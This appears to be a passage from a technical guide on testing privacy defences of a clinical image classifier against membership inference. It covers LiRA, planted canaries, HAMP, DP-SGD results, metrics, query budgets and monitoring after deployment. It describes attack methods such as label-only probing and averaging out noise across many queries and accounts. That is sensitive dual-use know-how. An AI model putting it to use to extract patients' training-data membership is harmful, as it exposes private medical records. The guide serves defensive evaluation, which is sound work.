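The test should include several different attacks. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a test on genetic data under a very loose privacy guarantee (ε = 200). At a false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA identified none of the members, but an attack that combined several signals identified 31%. The 31% is uncertain because the test was small, but an operator who ran only LiRA would have recorded no leakage.

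### Switching off the randomness

If the defence is random, the tester should hold the random numbers fixed and run the attack again. If the attack now succeeds, it failed before because the defence was unpredictable, and the operator should check how many repeats an attacker would need to overcome that unpredictability.

If the attack still fails, the tester should try it on the undefended classifier. If it fails there too, that suggests a fault in the attack. If it succeeds, that suggests something other than randomness is protecting the classifier, as with randomised smoothing, where pooling many answers provided the protection. The altered scores could also be disrupting only this particular attack, so the tester should try to design one that works despite them.

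### Measuring the cost at the same setting

The operator should measure how much the defence worsens decisions with the same settings it used in the attack tests. Otherwise it could report the privacy of a strong setting alongside the accuracy of a weak one.

Ullah and Khojasteh note that an attacker would need the undefended classifier to identify the inputs that a fixed defence always gets wrong. The operator has that classifier and its true scores, so it can list every test patient whose decision the defence changes and check whether these patients come mainly from one group.

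### What a 51% average can hide

Suppose a tester tries two membership attacks on 1,000 patients from the training data and 1,000 others. Attack A is always right about 2% of the people and guesses at random about the rest, so its average accuracy is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

Attacks A and B both score 51%, but A identifies 20 members with certainty. B has a 51% chance of being right about each person, so it reveals almost nothing about anyone.

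In the paper that introduced LiRA, Carlini and colleagues use a similar example to argue for measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags. If the attack may wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, A finds about 2% of the members and B about 0.1%. AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy, because more than half of it usually comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where a positive result is of little use to an attacker.

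Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, object that this measure still ignores how rare members are. If a share r of the candidates are members, the share of flagged people who really are members is

r · TPR / (r · TPR + (1 − r) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With r at 10%, a true-positive rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this comes to 69%. They require 95%, which would take a true-positive rate of about 17%. By this and their other criteria, they judge membership inference a weak threat to realistic classifiers, and they warn that relying on it can lead operators to choose needlessly strong defences.

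Their standard is strict, since someone who already suspects that a patient was in the training data could act on much weaker evidence. But the calculation is useful, and a test report should include it for a realistic share of members.

### Planting the most exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that even the true-positive rate can fail to reveal that someone's privacy is violated. If a system published whether one named patient was in its training data and revealed nothing about the other 9,999, an attack would find one member in 10,000. That true-positive rate of 0.01% would make the system look almost perfectly private. Adding more patients would lower the rate further, but the named patient would be just as exposed.

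Real classifiers have a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed image's membership 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled or to have unusual contents, such as a boat on land.

Few operators could train 20,000 classifiers, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 and planted 500 vulnerable records, called canaries, in the training data. For most defences, the canaries were ordinary images with random wrong labels, because a classifier can learn a random label only by memorising it. They used each canary to train half of the classifiers. This gave 32,000 membership guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant 16 false alarms. A test with only 500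 non-members could not measure a rate that low.

The attack did about as well on the canaries as on the most exposed real image. A clinic could run the same test on separate copies of its classifier, but it should never plant wrong labels in the one that doctors use.

### Five defences tested again

Aerni and colleagues used this method on five defences that have no mathematical guarantee. Only HAMP alters the classifier's outputs. RelaxLoss stops training from reducing the loss too far. SELENA trains a final model on predictions made for each record by models that were not trained on it. Self-supervised learning learns image features without labels, and data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images.

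*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) introduces HAMP, which first trains the classifier to be less confident. Then, for each query, it classifies an image of random noise and returns that image's scores, rearranged so that the classes keep the order they had for the real image. If the noise image scored 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19, the example lesion would get 0.31 for mole, 0.27 for melanoma, 0.23 for keratosis and 0.19 for other. Only the order of the classes depends on the lesion. With two classes, the order gives only the label, so a doctor who scans at a 10% risk could do no better with HAMP's scores than with label-only output.

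Chen and Pattabiraman reported that attacks identified only 0.8% of training-set members on average, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their test was fairly thorough, since it included label-only attacks and a LiRA attacker that trained 128 copies of the model with the defence in place. But they measured only the average over ordinary records.

Aerni and colleagues attacked HAMP using only its labels. They sent 18 shifted or flipped versions of each image, noted which ones the classifier labelled correctly, and used copies of the classifier to learn which patterns indicated membership. On ordinary images, this attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA did using HAMP's scores. On the canaries, it found 28.5% of members.

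The table gives the results for all the defences on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. DP-SGD serves as the comparison.

| Defence | Accuracy | Members found: LiRA, ordinary images | Members found: adapted test, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
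| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

(The canary figures for self-supervised learning assume that the attacker has the model's internals.)

Data-free distillation looked the most private of the five defences on ordinary images, but it was among the least private on the canaries. The adapted attacks also needed suitable canaries. Using only mislabelled images as canaries, they exposed 13.8% of members under SELENA, and adding near-duplicates of those images to the training data raised this to 52.7%.

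HAMP leaked the least of the five defences, but about ten times as much as DP-SGD at similar accuracy. The DP-SGD models resisted these attacks better than HAMP even though their ε values were in the thousands or higher, which made their formal guarantee meaningless. Earlier comparisons had made DP-SGD look worse by using versions with less than 80% accuracy.

HAMP's output step had some effect. LiRA found more than twice as many canaries with the step off as the label-only attack found with it on. Aerni and colleagues suspect that a more thorough label-only attack would close this gap. They tested only CIFAR-10 and don't claim that their attacks are the best possible, so every figure in the last column could be too low, including those for DP-SGD.

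### Plotting leakage against decision cost

The three DP-SGD rows also show why testing one setting isn't enough. Raising accuracy from 88.3% to 91.1% increased the leakage from 2.7% to 9.5%, but raising it by less than one more percentage point increased the leakage to 63.2%. An operator who had tested only one setting wouldn't have known how close it was to that jump.

For a defence that alters scores, the curve should show the cost to decisions instead of accuracy. Take the clinic that scans patients with a risk of 10% or more, and suppose it adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the log-odds. Suppose also that its most exposed record behaves like the unusual mole in the LiRA example, whose converted score averages 0.5 without the record in training and 3.0 with it, with a standard deviation of 1.0. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who averages n answers detects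 membership with probability

1 − Φ(3.09 − 2.5 / √(1 + σ²/n))

Here 2.5 is the difference between the two averages, and 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that only 0.1% of non-members would exceed.

| Noise (σ) | Net benefit | Membership detected, 1 query | Membership detected, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0478 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.0453 | 20% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 0.0406 | 9% | 27% |
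| 2.0 | 0.0284 | 2% | 26% |

In the one-query column, noise of 1.0 removes two-thirds of the leakage and reduces the net benefit by 15%. That looks like a good trade-off if the attacker can make only one query, but the same noise gives almost no protection against an attacker who can repeat the query 100 times, and the net benefit still falls by 15%. The operator should therefore draw a separate curve for each query budget.

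The chart should also include simple alternatives. Label-only output gave this clinic a net benefit of 0.0311, so noise of 2.0 is worse for patients than removing the scores. Song and Mittal made a similar comparison for a defence that builds a membership attacker into training, and found it did no better than stopping training early.

### A thousand queries and a million

If a tester sends 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and the defence never fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who sent a million such inputs would find about 3,000 failures. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails only once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Real attackers don't choose inputs at random, so they may find failures much sooner.

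More queries also average out more noise. An attacker with a million can detect differences about 32 times smaller than one with a thousand.

For attacks that search step by step, the guide recommends doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. If it does, the test stopped too early. The HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet, for example, looked far weaker with 5,000 queries than with 20,000.

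The operator can run its own classifier offline, without rate limits, so it may be able to send the million queries itself. If the defence adds fresh noise that averages to zero, the operator can skip those queries and run the attack on the true scores, which unlimited repeats would eventually reveal. If the leakage is acceptable even then, averaging is not a concern.

Whether a million queries is realistic depends on the service. At 100 queries a day per account, the attacker with three accounts would need about nine years to send them, while an attacker with 24,000 accounts would need ten hours.

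### After deployment

The operator should keep checking whether real use matches the test conditions. Besides monitoring queries as described earlier, it should count the patients whose decision would have been different with the true score. A rise in this count may mean the clinic is seeing more borderline patients than the test set contained.

Several events should trigger a new test:

- **The operator retrains the classifier.** Different records may now be exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez, re-evaluating LiRA, found that the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable across training runs than the list of those it flagged, so the operator should keep the full ranking for comparison.
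- **The service accepts or returns something new.** This could be an extra decimal place or a heat map. In the language model study, letting the attacker choose just the first word of each answer raised the copy's accuracy by about five percentage points.
- **Users change how they act on the score.** A new referral threshold changes the cost of the defence even if the leakage stays the same.
- **Query volumes exceed the tested budget, or researchers publish an attack on a similar defence.**

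Training 64 classifiers after every update would take a lot of compute. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes a check that takes less compute and needs only the deployed model. For each training record, the tester finds similar records that were not in the training data, or generates them with an image model. The tester then uses the scores of these neighbours to estimate the scores the record would have received from classifiers not trained on it.

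Suppose the converted scores of the unusual mole's neighbours have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The mole's score of 2.94 is 2.44 standard deviations above that average. A gap this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the classifier has probably memorised the mole's record. Neighbours that are too similar to the mole make the comparison less reliable, because memorising its record raises their scores too. An operator that saved an early version of the model during training can reduce this problem by scoring the neighbours with that version.

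In tests on three image datasets, the method was much better than an earlier one-model test and closed much of the gap to attacks that train extra models. But Rita and colleagues tested it on undefended models and two training-time defences, not on altered outputs. A defence like HAMP would hide the differences between scores that the method depends on. The operator should run the method on the true scores and run a label-only attack on the answers that the service returns.
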